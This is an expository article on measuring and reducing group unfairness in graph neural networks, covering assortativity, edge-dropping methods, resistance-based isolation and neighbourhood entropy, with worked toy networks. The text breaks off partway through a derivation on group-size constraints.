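# Fairness in graph neural networks at the level of graphs, neighbourhoods, embeddings and predictions

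## Graph neural networks, sensitive groups and the four levels of measurement

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for network data, such as people and their friendships, firms and their payments, or job seekers and the jobs they apply for. It predicts something about each person, or about each possible link between two people, using their own data and the data of those they are connected to. Lenders and job sites have adopted these models because data about a person's contacts can improve predictions, especially when the person's own record is short. Contacts also carry information about a person's sex, race and region, because people tend to know others like themselves. A model can therefore infer a person's group from their contacts, and its predictions can favour one group over another even if group membership was not an input. Researchers who study fairness in graph neural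 networks measure this difference between groups, look for where it arises and try to reduce it.

### Nodes, edges and message passing

A graph consists of nodes, which here usually represent people, and edges, each joining two nodes. Nodes that share an edge are neighbours. Each node has features, a list of numbers such as income or years of experience. The two most common tasks are node classification and link prediction. Node classification gives each node a label, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Link prediction scores a pair of nodes, for example to decide whether a site should show a job to a member.

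Suppose two networks connect the same eight people. Persons 1 to 4 belong to group A and persons 5 to 8 to group B. In both networks, each group forms a ring, 1-2-3-4-1 and 5-6-7-8-5, and four more edges connect the groups. In network 1 these edges are 1-5, 2-6, 3-7 and 4-8, so each person has one contact in the other group. In network 2 they are 3-7, 3-8, 4-7 and 4-8, so persons 3, 4, 7 and 8 have two such contacts each and the other four people have none. Persons 1, 2, 3 and 5 are qualified, say for a loan, and a model tries to predict this true label. Each person has a single feature, +1 in group A and −1 in group B. This keeps the arithmetic short, although real features seldom identify a group so perfectly.

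| Person | Group | Feature | Qualified | Neighbours in network 1 | Neighbours in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1 | yes | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | A | +1 | yes | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | A | +1 | yes | 2, 4, 7 | 2, 4, 7, 8 |
| 4 | A | +1 | no | 1, 3, 8 | 1, 3, 7, 8 |
| 5 | B | −1 | yes | 1, 6, 8 | 6, 8 |
| 6 | B | −1 | no | 2, 5, 7 | 5, 7 |
| 7 | B | −1 | no | 3, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 6, 8 |
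| 8 | B | −1 | no | 4, 5, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 7 |

A graph neural network works through such data in rounds. In each round it updates every node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours, a step known as message passing. Starting from the features, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, one round computes

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} \psi\big(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$. The function $\psi$ turns a neighbour's vector into a message, $\bigoplus$ pools the messages by a rule that ignores their order, such as a sum, mean or maximum, and $\phi$ merges the result with the node's own vector. Training adjusts the parameters of $\psi$ and $\phi$. A node's vector after the last round is its embedding, and a final layer turns embeddings into predictions. Models differ mainly in how they weigh the neighbours. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural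 Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) adopts a classification in which convolutional networks use fixed weights, attentional networks calculate a weight from the features of the two nodes, and the formula above is the general case.

In the simplest version, which has no learned weights, a node's new value is the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. In network 1, person 1 starts at +1, persons 2 and 4 contribute +1 each and person 5 contributes −1, so the new value is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Everyone else in group A has the same mix of neighbours and also moves to 0.5, and everyone in group B moves to −0.5. In network 2, person 1 has only persons 2 and 4 as neighbours and stays at +1, while person 3 has two neighbours from each group and falls to (1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = 0.2. A second round averages the updated values, which already reflect the neighbours' neighbours,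 and takes person 1 in network 1 to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector depends on everyone within $k$ steps of it.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not remove it

A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as sex, race or region, by which a model should not discriminate, and a group is the set of nodes with the same value of that attribute. The law often defines which attributes are sensitive. *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs* (Laclau, Largeron and Choudhary, 2022) cites two examples from the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act sets a similar rule for employers.

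Deleting the sensitive attribute from the features is not enough, even for ordinary tabular data, because other columns carry information about it. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict applicants' gender from financial and other non-sensitive features with an AUC of 0.65. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, so these features leaked a modest amount of information about gender.

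Graph data also include people's connections. When members of the same group tend to be connected (homophily), most of a person's neighbours belong to that person's group, and the vectors they pass on carry the group's typical values. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes how embeddings come to encode the group in this way even when the input features exclude it. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) write in *FairProp* that message passing can amplify bias already present in the edges.

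Averaging can amplify the difference between groups relative to the variation within them, even when the gap between the groups shrinks, as it did in network 1 above (from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5). This happens when the variation within each group shrinks faster than the gap. Suppose that a feature differs by $\delta$ between the two groups on average and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each, and that every person has $k$ neighbours, a share $p$ of them from their own group. Averaging over the neighbours leaves a gap of $(2p-1)\delta$ and, if the neighbours' values vary independently within each group, a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. How easily the groups can be told apart depends on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, which averaging multiplies by $(2p-1)\sqrt{k}$.

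With 25 neighbours, 80% of them from the person's own group, the factor is 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the gender scores in the credit data followed bell curves of equal width, tripling the ratio would raise an AUC of 0.65 to about 0.88. The network is hypothetical and nobody has measured this effect on those applicants, but the calculation illustrates how a weak proxy can become a strong one. The factor can also be below 1, in which case message passing makes the groups harder to tell apart. With three neighbours, two of them from the person's own group, it is about 0.58. When own-group and other-group neighbours are equally common, it is zero.

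Two groups' embeddings can differ even when their input features do not. *Fairness in Graph Mining*, by Dong, Ma and colleagues, illustrates this with a toy network in which the features have the same distribution everywhere but most edges run within groups. After message passing, the two groups' embeddings lie apart, because the embeddings of people in a tight cluster move towards a common value, which can differ between clusters.

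Credit scoring shows what this can mean for an applicant. Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016), in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, took as their starting point firms such as Lenddo, which reportedly scored applicants partly on who their friends were and on information about those friends. In their mathematical model each person has a true creditworthiness, people befriend others of similar creditworthiness, and the lender sees a noisy financial record for each person together with some of the friendships. The lender's best estimate $\mu_i$ for person $i$ then satisfies

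$$\mu_i = \frac{c\,y_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \mu_j}{c + d_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the person's own record, $c$ is the reliability of a record and $d_i$ is the number of friends. This is a weighted average of a person's own data and the estimates for their neighbours, the same kind of operation as message passing. Take $c = 1$ and two people who have only each other as friends. Solving the two equations gives each of them a score of two thirds of their own record plus one third of the friend's. An applicant with a record of 0 and a friend at +3 scores +1, and an applicant with the same record and a friend at −3 scores −1.

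The homophily in that model is in creditworthiness, the label, and the model has no sensitive attribute. It can still disadvantage a group if friendships also follow group lines and that group has weaker records on average, for instance because its members have had less access to credit. Members with sound records then lose points because of their friends' records, and removing race from the data would not change the result.

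Graph-based lending has since grown well beyond start-ups. *Credit Risk Analysis for SMEs Using Graph Neural Networks in Supply Chain* (2025) describes a default-prediction model trained on small-business lending data from the Chinese company Ant. The data has 8.6 million nodes and 21.1 million edges, and the edges in its business graph include transactions and social ties. In the EU, however, social networks do not count as an external source of information for lenders under the consumer credit directive that began to apply on 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023).

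In job recommendation, the edges come from behaviour. *LinkSAGE* (2024) presents a graph neural network for job matching at LinkedIn, where the job search and recommendation service handles over 85 million applications a week. Its graph connects a member to a job when the member saves it, clicks on it or applies. One round of message passing adds data about those jobs to the member's embedding, and a second adds data about other people who responded to them. If women and men have tended to apply for different jobs, most of those other people will share the member's sex, and the embedding can reflect it even if the data has no field for sex. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later LinkedIn system that supplies embeddings from one graph of members, jobs, recruiters and courses to several products. Sharing embeddings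 saves engineering work, but anything they encode about a group can reach every product that uses them.

Laclau and colleagues cite a study of XING, a professional networking site, which found less qualified men ranked above more qualified women. That finding concerns the ranking as a whole and does not isolate the network's effect.

### Group, individual and counterfactual fairness

Group fairness requires some statistic, such as the approval rate or the error rate, to be about equal across groups. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) defines the violation as $|U(V_{S=s}) - U(V_{S=s'})|$, where $U$ is the chosen statistic and $V_{S=s}$ and $V_{S=s'}$ are the sets of nodes whose sensitive attribute has the values $s$ and $s'$. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar outcomes, regardless of group. Counterfactual fairness requires that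 a person's outcome would have been the same if their sensitive attribute had been different.

Most of the graph literature concerns group fairness, partly because it requires only group labels. Individual fairness requires a defensible measure of how similar two people are, and counterfactual fairness requires an account of what else would have changed along with the sensitive attribute. That account is hard to give for a network, since a person of another sex or race might well have had different friends. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy a group criterion even if it approved the qualified applicants in one group and picked applicants at random in the other.

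The choice also depends on what a data set records. Li, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness of Classification Using Users' Social Relationships in Online Peer-To-Peer Lending*, studied over a million loan records from the American lending site Prosper. The records held no demographic information, so they could not test group fairness. They computed a social score for each borrower from the repayment records of the borrower's connections and gave it to a range of classifiers. To test individual fairness, they looked for loans that matched on every non-social feature and had nearly equal social scores, and found that some of these received different decisions. Part of this result is to be expected, because any yes-or-no rule that uses a continuous score will separate some near-identical cases at the threshold. Their counterfactual test is more informative. When they gave a borrower many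 friends with a low risk of default, or many with a high risk, the classifier's treatment of the borrower changed. This shows that social ties affect the decision, but the test did not consider the borrower's own group, so it doesn't show which groups are disadvantaged.

### Four levels on one path

A gap between groups in the final decisions can arise at several stages. A survey by Chen and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2024) sorts fairness measures into four families, which apply to the graph, the neighbourhood, the embedding and the prediction. This order matches the order of processing. The graph's edges determine who is in each person's neighbourhood, message passing turns neighbourhoods into embeddings, and the final layer turns embeddings into predictions.

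| Level | What the measures examine | What they require | Possible before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | How far edges stay within groups across the whole network, for example by assortativity, which is homophily corrected for what random mixing would give | Edges and group labels | Yes |
| Neighbourhood | The mix of groups among each person's neighbours | Edges and group labels | Yes |
| Embedding | Whether a probe, a separate classifier, can guess the group from the embeddings | Embeddings and group labels | No |
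| Prediction | Whether outcomes differ between groups, for example by the statistical parity gap, the difference in the rate of positive predictions | Predictions and group labels; for some criteria also the true labels | No |

Because the graph and neighbourhood measures involve no model, an analyst can use them before training to decide whether a network needs attention, and can compute them again after adding or removing edges. They don't measure how strongly a particular model will rely on those edges. The embedding and prediction measures do reflect the model, but they apply only to the model that produced the vectors or decisions, so an analyst must compute them again after retraining. All four families need group labels for at least a good part of the population, so none of them could have been computed on the Prosper data.

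Other surveys divide the field differently. Laclau and colleagues use three families (structural measures, representation bias and prediction bias), and the structural family covers the first two of Chen and colleagues' levels. Separating those two levels is useful when contact between groups is concentrated in a few people, as in network 2. Dong and colleagues instead organise the field by notion of fairness, including group, individual and counterfactual fairness.

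Fairness at an early level may not carry over to later levels. Kariotakis and Konar object that several methods train for fair embeddings without specifying how that fairness transfers to the final task. Their analysis indicates that the last step, from embedding to prediction, can itself widen or narrow a gap between groups.

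## Graph-level fairness and the separation of groups in the whole network

Graph-level measures describe how separated the groups in a network are, and algorithms that change the network's edges can also use them as objectives. The oldest measures count edges within and between groups. Newer ones use distances or flows through the network, because two networks with the same edge counts can differ in how easily people reach each other.

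### Homophily ratio and assortativity

The homophily ratio $h$ is the fraction of edges that join two members of the same group. Networks 1 and 2 each have 12 edges, eight of them within groups, so both have a ratio of 8/12 = 2/3.

Whether 2/3 is high depends on the sizes of the groups. The assortativity coefficient, which Newman defined in *Mixing patterns in networks*, subtracts the ratio that random mixing would give and rescales the result so that full separation scores 1:

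$$r = \frac{h - \sum_i a_i^2}{1 - \sum_i a_i^2}$$

Each edge has two ends, and $a_i$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to group $i$. If ends paired up at random, both ends of an edge would belong to group $i$ with probability $a_i^2$. In networks 1 and 2 each group has half of the ends, so the expected share of edges within groups would be 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and $r$ = (2/3 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 1/3. For comparison, Newman found an assortativity by race of 0.62 among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992.

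With two groups, the formula for assortativity simplifies to the share of group A's contacts who belong to A minus the share of group B's contacts who belong to A. In network 1 these shares are 2/3 and 1/3.

The correction for chance matters most when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to the other, and everyone makes the same number of contacts without regard to group. The homophily ratio is then 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, while the assortativity is 0. For groups of 98% and 2%, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) calculate in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* that random mixing gives a ratio of 0.96. An analyst who compared the raw ratios would conclude that the second network is more segregated, although neither is segregated.

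Under Newman's definition, an assortativity of 0 means random mixing. The survey by Chen and colleagues incorrectly says it means that all edges run between different groups. A network with only cross-group edges has a negative assortativity. With two groups the value is −1, and with more groups it is closer to 0 because random mixing then also produces mostly cross-group edges. For example, four people who all know each other and all belong to different groups form a network with an assortativity of −1/3.

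The assortativity $r$ also has a wide margin of error in small networks. Newman's method estimates the standard error by removing each edge in turn, recomputing $r$, and taking the square root of the summed squared changes. For network 1 this gives about 0.31, so an assortativity of 1/3 on 12 edges is hard to distinguish from random mixing.

In a network with two groups, a homophily ratio of 0 reveals group membership as fully as a ratio of 1, so a lower ratio is not always fairer. If every edge connects people from different groups, knowing one contact's group is enough to identify a person's own. For example, a network of couples that each consist of a man and a woman has a ratio of 0 by sex, and a person's sex can be inferred from their partner's. Averaging over neighbours multiplies the separation of the groups by $(2p-1)\sqrt{k}$, as derived in the previous section, and this factor has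 the same size at $p = 0$ as at $p = 1$. A sensible target for a two-group network is therefore an assortativity of 0. With three or more groups, a ratio of 0 rules out only the neighbours' own groups and may leave several possibilities.

### Small minorities and one-sided preferences

One weakness of assortativity is that it depends on group sizes as well as on nodes' preference for their own group. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, generated networks with a fixed preference for one's own group and varied only the size of the minority. As the minority shrank, assortativity fell from 0.6 towards 0.

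Their data from GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate, shows why this happens. Women make up 6% of the network, and the assortativity by gender is 0.04. The edge counts imply that about 9% of women's ties are to women, against about 5% of men's. Assortativity measures this difference of four percentage points, which is small even though women's ties are nearly twice as likely as men's to lead to a woman. Karimi and Oliveira adjust for this by dividing the share of edges between each pair of groups by the product of the groups' population shares, which raises the GitHub value to about 0.15. Among computer scientists, unadjusted assortativity rose between 1980 and 2010 as women's share grew from 11% to 21%, while the adjusted value stayed near 0.15.

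The adjusted value is better for judging whether people prefer their own group, while the unadjusted value is suited to predicting how much a contact reveals about a person's group. For that prediction, a difference of four points is small, although a model that combines many contacts can still use it.

A single number also can't capture one-sided preferences. In another of Karimi and Oliveira's examples, both the minority and the majority favour the minority. Assortativity is 0 because both groups spread their links in the same proportions. This value correctly reflects that contacts don't reveal group membership, but it doesn't measure the difference in popularity between the groups.

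Mironov and Prokhorenkova raise two further objections. The lowest possible assortativity varies with the number of groups, and removing a cross-group edge can sometimes lower the score when it ought to rise. Their alternative for two groups is

$$h_{\text{unb}} = \frac{\sqrt{e_{AA}\,e_{BB}} - e_{AB}}{\sqrt{e_{AA}\,e_{BB}} + e_{AB}}$$

where $e_{AA}$ and $e_{BB}$ are the fractions of edges within each group and $e_{AB}$ is half the fraction between them. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random mixing. Networks 1 and 2 again score 1/3, and the GitHub counts give 0.15, close to the adjusted assortativity. The choice of measure can change a ranking. When Mironov and Prokhorenkova drew 1,000 pairs of molecular graphs and asked which of each pair was more homophilic, the homophily ratio and assortativity agreed on only 73% of them.

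### Dropping edges to reduce separation

A graph-level measure becomes an objective when an algorithm changes the edges to move it. Suppose that an algorithm keeps each within-group edge with probability $q_w$ and each cross-group edge with probability $q_c$. Out of $m$ edges, it keeps on average $q_w h m$ within groups and $q_c(1-h)m$ between them. The new homophily ratio, calculated from these expected counts, is

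$$h' = \frac{q_w h}{q_w h + q_c (1-h)}$$

To bring $h'$ to 1/2, the algorithm must set $q_w/q_c = (1-h)/h$. In network 1, where $h = 2/3$, it must keep within-group edges at half the rate of cross-group edges. If it keeps all four cross-group edges and keeps each of the eight within-group edges with probability 1/2, four of each kind remain on average.

*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) is an early and widely used method of this type. It keeps within-group edges with probability $1/2 - \delta$ and cross-group edges with probability $1/2 + \delta$, and draws a new random copy of the network for each pass over the training data. At $\delta = 0$ it drops half of all edges regardless of group. With these rates, the ratio in the formula reaches 1/2 when $\delta = h - 1/2$. For network 1, this value is 1/6, so the method keeps a third of the within-group edges and two thirds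 of the cross-group edges.

Spinelli and colleagues instead fixed $\delta$ at 0.25 in their main experiments, which balances a two-group network only if its original ratio is 0.75. In network 1, this setting would leave on average two edges within groups and three between them, for a ratio of 0.4. The maximum, $\delta = 1/2$, removes every within-group edge. They describe this as maximum fairness, but with two groups, each remaining contact reveals a person's group.

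Overshooting can be large where there is little homophily at the start. One network of 1,034 Facebook users, from the collection that Spinelli and colleagues used, has an assortativity by gender of 0.06. The formula with $\delta$ = 0.25 lowers this to about −0.4. Overshooting did not visibly harm their embeddings on the larger Facebook data, where probes predicted gender with an accuracy of 50 to 51%, against 53 to 59% for Fairwalk, a competing method that rebalances random walks. This near-chance accuracy is reassuring, but it applies only to embeddings from node2vec, the random-walk method they combined with FairDrop.

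FairDrop had mixed results in link prediction. The experiments used three citation networks, with a paper's topic standing in for a sensitive attribute. They measured the dyadic parity gap, which is the difference between the predicted rates of within-group and cross-group links. With an attentional network, FairDrop reduced the gap from 54.9 to 48.9 points on Cora and from 42.3 to 37.4 on PubMed, but did not reduce it on Citeseer. With a convolutional network, it reduced the gap by at most 1.4 points on any dataset. FairAdj, which learns new edge weights, lowered the gap on Cora to 32.3 points, but its accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 82.4% for the convolutional network with FairDrop. FairDrop's main advantage was speed: it trained in 2 seconds, while FairAdj took 16 to 41.

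A newer test was less favourable to FairDrop. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, compared methods for producing fair synthetic networks and trained node classifiers on the results. On Pokec-z, a regional part of a Slovak social network, a standard convolutional network had 67.8% accuracy and a statistical parity gap by gender of 3.7 points. With FairDrop, accuracy fell to about 63%, and the gap rose to 4.5 points at the weaker of two settings and 10.8 at the stronger. The correction may have overshot, but the comparison did not test this.

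Wang and colleagues' own method trains a network generator on the real edges and a counterfactual version of them. In the counterfactual version, the link between two people from the same group depends on the most similar pair from different groups, and vice versa. The method brought the gap on Pokec-z to 1.6 points at an accuracy of 66.8%.

They measure separation by the probability of a link within groups divided by the probability of a link between groups, with 1 as the target. In network 1, 8 of the 12 possible same-group pairs and 4 of the 16 mixed pairs have an edge, so the ratio is (2/3)/(1/4), or about 2.7. They also report the same ratio for the absence of a link, which is much less useful because almost all pairs in a large network are unlinked, so the ratio is near 1 however separated the groups are. For both Pokec networks it was 1.000 before and after the intervention.

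Another approach is to weaken only some within-group edges. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* selects those that touch a hub (a node with many contacts) or form part of a triangle. During message passing, the method either drops these edges or reduces their weight. The rule can select many edges, because the experiments set the hub threshold between the 40th and 60th percentiles and an edge needs only one end above it. In network 2, with the threshold at the median, the rule selects six of the eight within-group edges. It leaves out 1-2 and 5-6, which join people who have no contacts in the other group. Training also penalises the statistical parity gap directly, so the lower gaps reported on five data sets reflect both interventions.

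### Distance and flow between groups

Edge counts don't show how far apart people are. The most direct way to measure this is the average number of steps between members of different groups, but that average is the same in both example networks. In network 1, every person is on average two steps from members of the other group. In network 2, the average is 1.5 steps for persons 3, 4, 7 and 8 and 2.5 for the rest, so the overall average is also two.

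Shortest paths ignore alternative routes, and flow-based measures include them. The most common one treats each edge as a one-ohm resistor. The effective resistance $R_{uv}$ between nodes $u$ and $v$ is the voltage needed to send one unit of current from one to the other:

$$R_{uv} = (\mathbf{e}_u - \mathbf{e}_v)^{\top} L^{\dagger} (\mathbf{e}_u - \mathbf{e}_v)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_u$ is a vector with a 1 in position $u$ and zeros elsewhere. $L$ is the Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of contacts on the diagonal and −1 for each edge, and $L^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse. The edge between persons 1 and 5 in network 1 would give a resistance of 1 by itself, but the other routes between them lower it to 7/12. Equivalently, someone who starts at $u$ and moves to a random contact at each step needs on average $2mR_{uv}$ steps to reach $v$ and return, which is 14 steps for persons 1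 and 5.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Curto and Oliver (2023) build three group measures on this quantity in *Structural Group Unfairness*. A group's isolation is its members' average total resistance to everyone in the network. Its diameter is the average of each member's resistance to the person hardest for them to reach. Its control is the average of each member's summed resistance to direct contacts, and this sum is high for people who act as bridges. Unfairness is the difference between groups on each measure. New edges can lower isolation for everyone, but the network-wide average of control is fixed at $2 - 2/n$ for $n$ nodes, so one group can gain control only if another loses it.

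| Measure | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily ratio | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Assortativity | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average steps between members of different groups | 2 | 2 |
| Average total resistance, everyone | 4.83 | 6.29 |
| Average total resistance, persons 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 4.83 | 7.57 |
| Average total resistance, persons 3, 4, 7 and 8 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| Difference in isolation between groups A and B | 0 | 0 |

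Resistance is the only measure in the table that distinguishes the networks. Network 2 is harder to get around in, mainly for the four people without cross-group contacts. Even so, the difference in isolation between the groups is zero, because the groups are mirror images of each other and a comparison of group averages does not capture inequality within a group.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found women more isolated than men in all three real social networks they examined. In the Facebook network of 1,034 users, average isolation was 221 for women and 180 for men. Assortativity by gender in this network is only 0.06, so groups can mix almost at random and still have unequal access. However, the averages are sensitive to poorly connected people. Someone with a single contact has a resistance of at least 1 to everybody else, and so a total resistance above 1,000 in this network. If such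 people were about four percentage points more common among women, that alone could produce the gap.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues reduce the gap by adding edges. They object to deleting edges because it would break existing relationships, which is a serious concern if a platform changes the real network but less so if it only alters a training copy, as FairDrop does. Their algorithm identifies the most isolated group, adds an edge between the two people with the highest resistance, at least one of whom must belong to that group, then recomputes all resistances and repeats. Adding an edge never raises any resistance. Fifty new edges reduced the Facebook gap from 41.6 to 10.3. In a Google+ network with about 254,000 edges, 5,000 new ones reduced it from 276 to 37, while 5,000 random edges reduced it to 129.

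Recomputing every resistance is slow in large networks. Liu, Zehmakan and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks*, prove that choosing the best set of new edges for a related objective is NP-hard, and give an approximate algorithm whose running time grows linearly and which handles millions of nodes. They minimise

$$F = (1-\lambda)\,R_G + \lambda\,(I_S^2 + I_T^2)$$

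where $R_G$ is the resistance of the whole network, $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the isolation of the two groups, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Squaring gives more weight to improvements for the more isolated group. It doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. If isolation fell from 180 and 220 to 100 and 190, the sum of squares would drop from 80,800 to 46,100 while the gap widened from 40 to 90. An analyst who uses this objective should therefore check the gap separately.

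### How much structure explains about fairness

In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) collected 14 such measures and tested how closely these track the fairness of a model trained for link prediction.

| What the measures describe | Measures |
|---|---|
| A person's position in the network | Closeness to everyone else; betweenness, or how many shortest paths pass through the person; prestige, or how central the person's contacts are |
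| A person's surroundings | Number of contacts; number of contacts those contacts have; how little the contacts know each other; how mixed the contacts are by group |
| Flow | Isolation; diameter; control; information unfairness, or differences in how random walks spread within and between groups |
| The groups as wholes | Assortativity; average distance between groups; whether contacts are equally concentrated in a few members of each group |

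The measure of mixing among contacts is similar to neighbourhood entropy. For measures that score each person, except those based on resistance, Marey and colleagues divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the overall average.

Real networks with known groups are scarce, so the researchers generated their own. In their model, people join one at a time and attach to existing members with a probability that rises with the member's number of contacts, plus a bonus of $e^{\beta} - 1$ for members of the same group. The parameter $\beta$ controls homophily, and $\alpha$ sets the groups' shares. They fitted the remaining settings to three real networks: political blogs grouped by affiliation (assortativity 0.81), the Facebook network of 1,034 users grouped by gender, and French research co-authors grouped by gender (assortativity 0.10). Combining 32 values of $\alpha$ with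 32 of $\beta$ gave 1,024 networks for each of the three cases.

They then trained three standard methods (node2vec, a matrix factorisation and a graph convolutional network) on 80% of the edges and used each to recommend ten contacts per person. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicted the fairness of the recommendations from the structural measures. Its $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was at least 0.99 for statistical parity and between 0.91 and 0.97 for equal opportunity. Assortativity alone gave 81% to 97% of these $R^2$ values.

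The figures are less surprising than they look, because statistical parity here compares links within groups with links between them, and a method that recommends contacts resembling existing ones will largely reproduce the existing proportions. In addition, only $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varied systematically within each use case, so any measures from which a random forest can infer both values will predict whatever depends on them. Real networks differ in many more ways, so an $R^2$ above 0.90 should not be expected when comparing, say, two companies' networks.

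Six fairness-aware methods, not including FairDrop, went through a similar test on 256 networks per use case, because training them on all 1,024 would have taken too much computation. Fairness varied far more across networks than accuracy did, and no method was best everywhere. On the blog networks, DeBayes, FLIP and MORAL combined higher accuracy with better statistical parity. On the friendship networks, FLIP and CrossWalk were fairest but lost some predictive performance. On the co-author networks, only DeBayes clearly improved fairness. Marey and colleagues conclude that a method works when it addresses the actual source of bias in a network. For example, they think DeBayes succeeded on co-author networks because it corrects for people's number of contacts. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and no experiment removed the proposed mechanism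 to test them.

Marey and colleagues also asked whether other structural properties matter once assortativity is held constant. They converted all values to ranks, removed the part that assortativity predicts, and correlated what remained. They focused on the mix of groups among people's contacts, the concentration of contacts within each group, and information unfairness. All three kept a statistically significant association with statistical parity, but their associations with equal opportunity changed sign between methods and use cases.

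This is good evidence that assortativity alone is not enough to predict how a method will behave, but weaker evidence about what else matters. Once assortativity is fixed, these networks differ mainly in the size of their groups, which affects all three properties. Group size could therefore explain part of the remaining association, and testing this would require networks with fixed group shares.

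The results cover only link prediction in synthetic, undirected networks with a binary sensitive attribute, so they do not extend to follower networks, where links have a direction, or to attributes with more than two values, such as race. Marey and colleagues note that a full causal analysis would need further assumptions. The versions of the assortativity formula printed in the study's appendix do not give 0 for random mixing, so a reproduction should use Newman's formula instead.

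## Neighbourhood-level fairness and the mix of groups around each node

Networks 1 and 2 have the same homophily ratio and assortativity, even though half the people in network 2 have no contact in the other group. Neighbourhood-level measures give each person a score based on their contacts and then average the scores. They suit graph neural networks because one round of message passing pools information from the same contacts.

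### Exact fairness, relaxed fairness and entropy

Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness*, define a node's neighbourhood as exactly fair if every group has the same number of members in it:

$$|N_i^{s}| = |N_i^{s'}| \quad \text{for all groups } s, s'$$

Here $N_i^s$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours that belong to group $s$. In network 2, persons 3, 4, 7 and 8 meet this condition because each has two neighbours from each group. Nobody in network 1 meets it, since everyone there has three neighbours, who cannot split evenly into two groups.

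The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of groups grows. With seven groups, a node's number of neighbours must be a multiple of seven. The relaxed version only requires the node's own group $s_i$ to tie with the largest other group:

$$|N_i^{s_i}| = \max_{s \neq s_i} |N_i^{s}|$$

Guessing a person's group from the most common group among their contacts will then be right at most half the time. When there are only two groups, the versions are the same.

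Both versions give only a yes or a no. Neighbourhood entropy is a graded score:

$$E_i = -\sum_{s} p_{is} \log_K p_{is}$$

where $p_{is}$ is the share of node $i$'s neighbours in group $s$ and $K$ is the number of groups. It is 0 if all neighbours belong to one group and 1 if all groups are equally common. The network's score is the average over all nodes. Chen and colleagues write the logarithm without a base and give 1 as the maximum, which is correct only if the base is $K$. With natural logarithms, two groups could score at most 0.69, and with base 2, seven groups could score up to 2.81.

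In network 1, everyone has two thirds of their contacts in one group and a third in the other, so everyone has an entropy of 0.918. In network 2, persons 1, 2, 5 and 6 have an entropy of 0 and the other four have an entropy of 1. The average there is 0.5, so entropy distinguishes the two networks.

Entropy also depends on how many contacts a person has. Someone with a single contact always scores 0, and someone with four contacts in a seven-group network can score at most 0.71. A low average may therefore mean that people have few contacts rather than that they avoid other groups.

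### Diversity and disclosure

A person's contacts can reveal their group even when entropy is high. In network 1, most of each person's contacts belong to that person's own group, so guessing the majority group is right for all eight people. In network 2, the same rule is right for persons 1, 2, 5 and 6 but has to guess at random for the others, so it gets six of eight right on average. Contacts therefore reveal more about group membership in network 1, even though it has the higher entropy. In larger networks, the own-group share varies from person to person and the rule makes more mistakes, but entropy still does not measure how many.

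The opposite error occurs when one group is small. In the earlier example of random mixing with a 10% minority, contacts give no information about anyone's group, but a typical neighbourhood is 90% majority and has an entropy of only 0.47. Entropy is a reasonable measure of how varied people's contacts are, but to find out whether contacts disclose group membership, an analyst has to compare the neighbourhoods of the two groups.

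### Equal numbers when groups differ in size

The ideal of equal numbers has a consequence that is easy to overlook in an undirected network, where every edge counts as a contact for both of its ends. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the total numbers of contacts that the members of groups A and B have. If everyone's contacts are half from each group, group A has $D_A/2$ contacts in group B, and group B has $D_B/2$ contacts in group A. These are the same edges, so

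$$\frac{D_A}{2} = \frac{D_B}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_A = D_B$$

Both groups must have the same total number of connections, regardless of size. A 10% minority therefore needs nine times the majority's average number of connections. In a population of 1,000 where the 900 majority members have ten connections each, the 100 minority members would need 90 each.

Evenly mixed neighbourhoods can be impossible with a 1% minority. If 990 majority members have ten contacts each, the ten minority members need 990 each, half of them within their own group, which has only nine other people.

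A target that matches population shares avoids this problem. Suppose everyone, whatever their own group, has a share $q$ of their contacts in group A. Counting the cross-group edges from each side gives $(1-q)D_A = q D_B$, so

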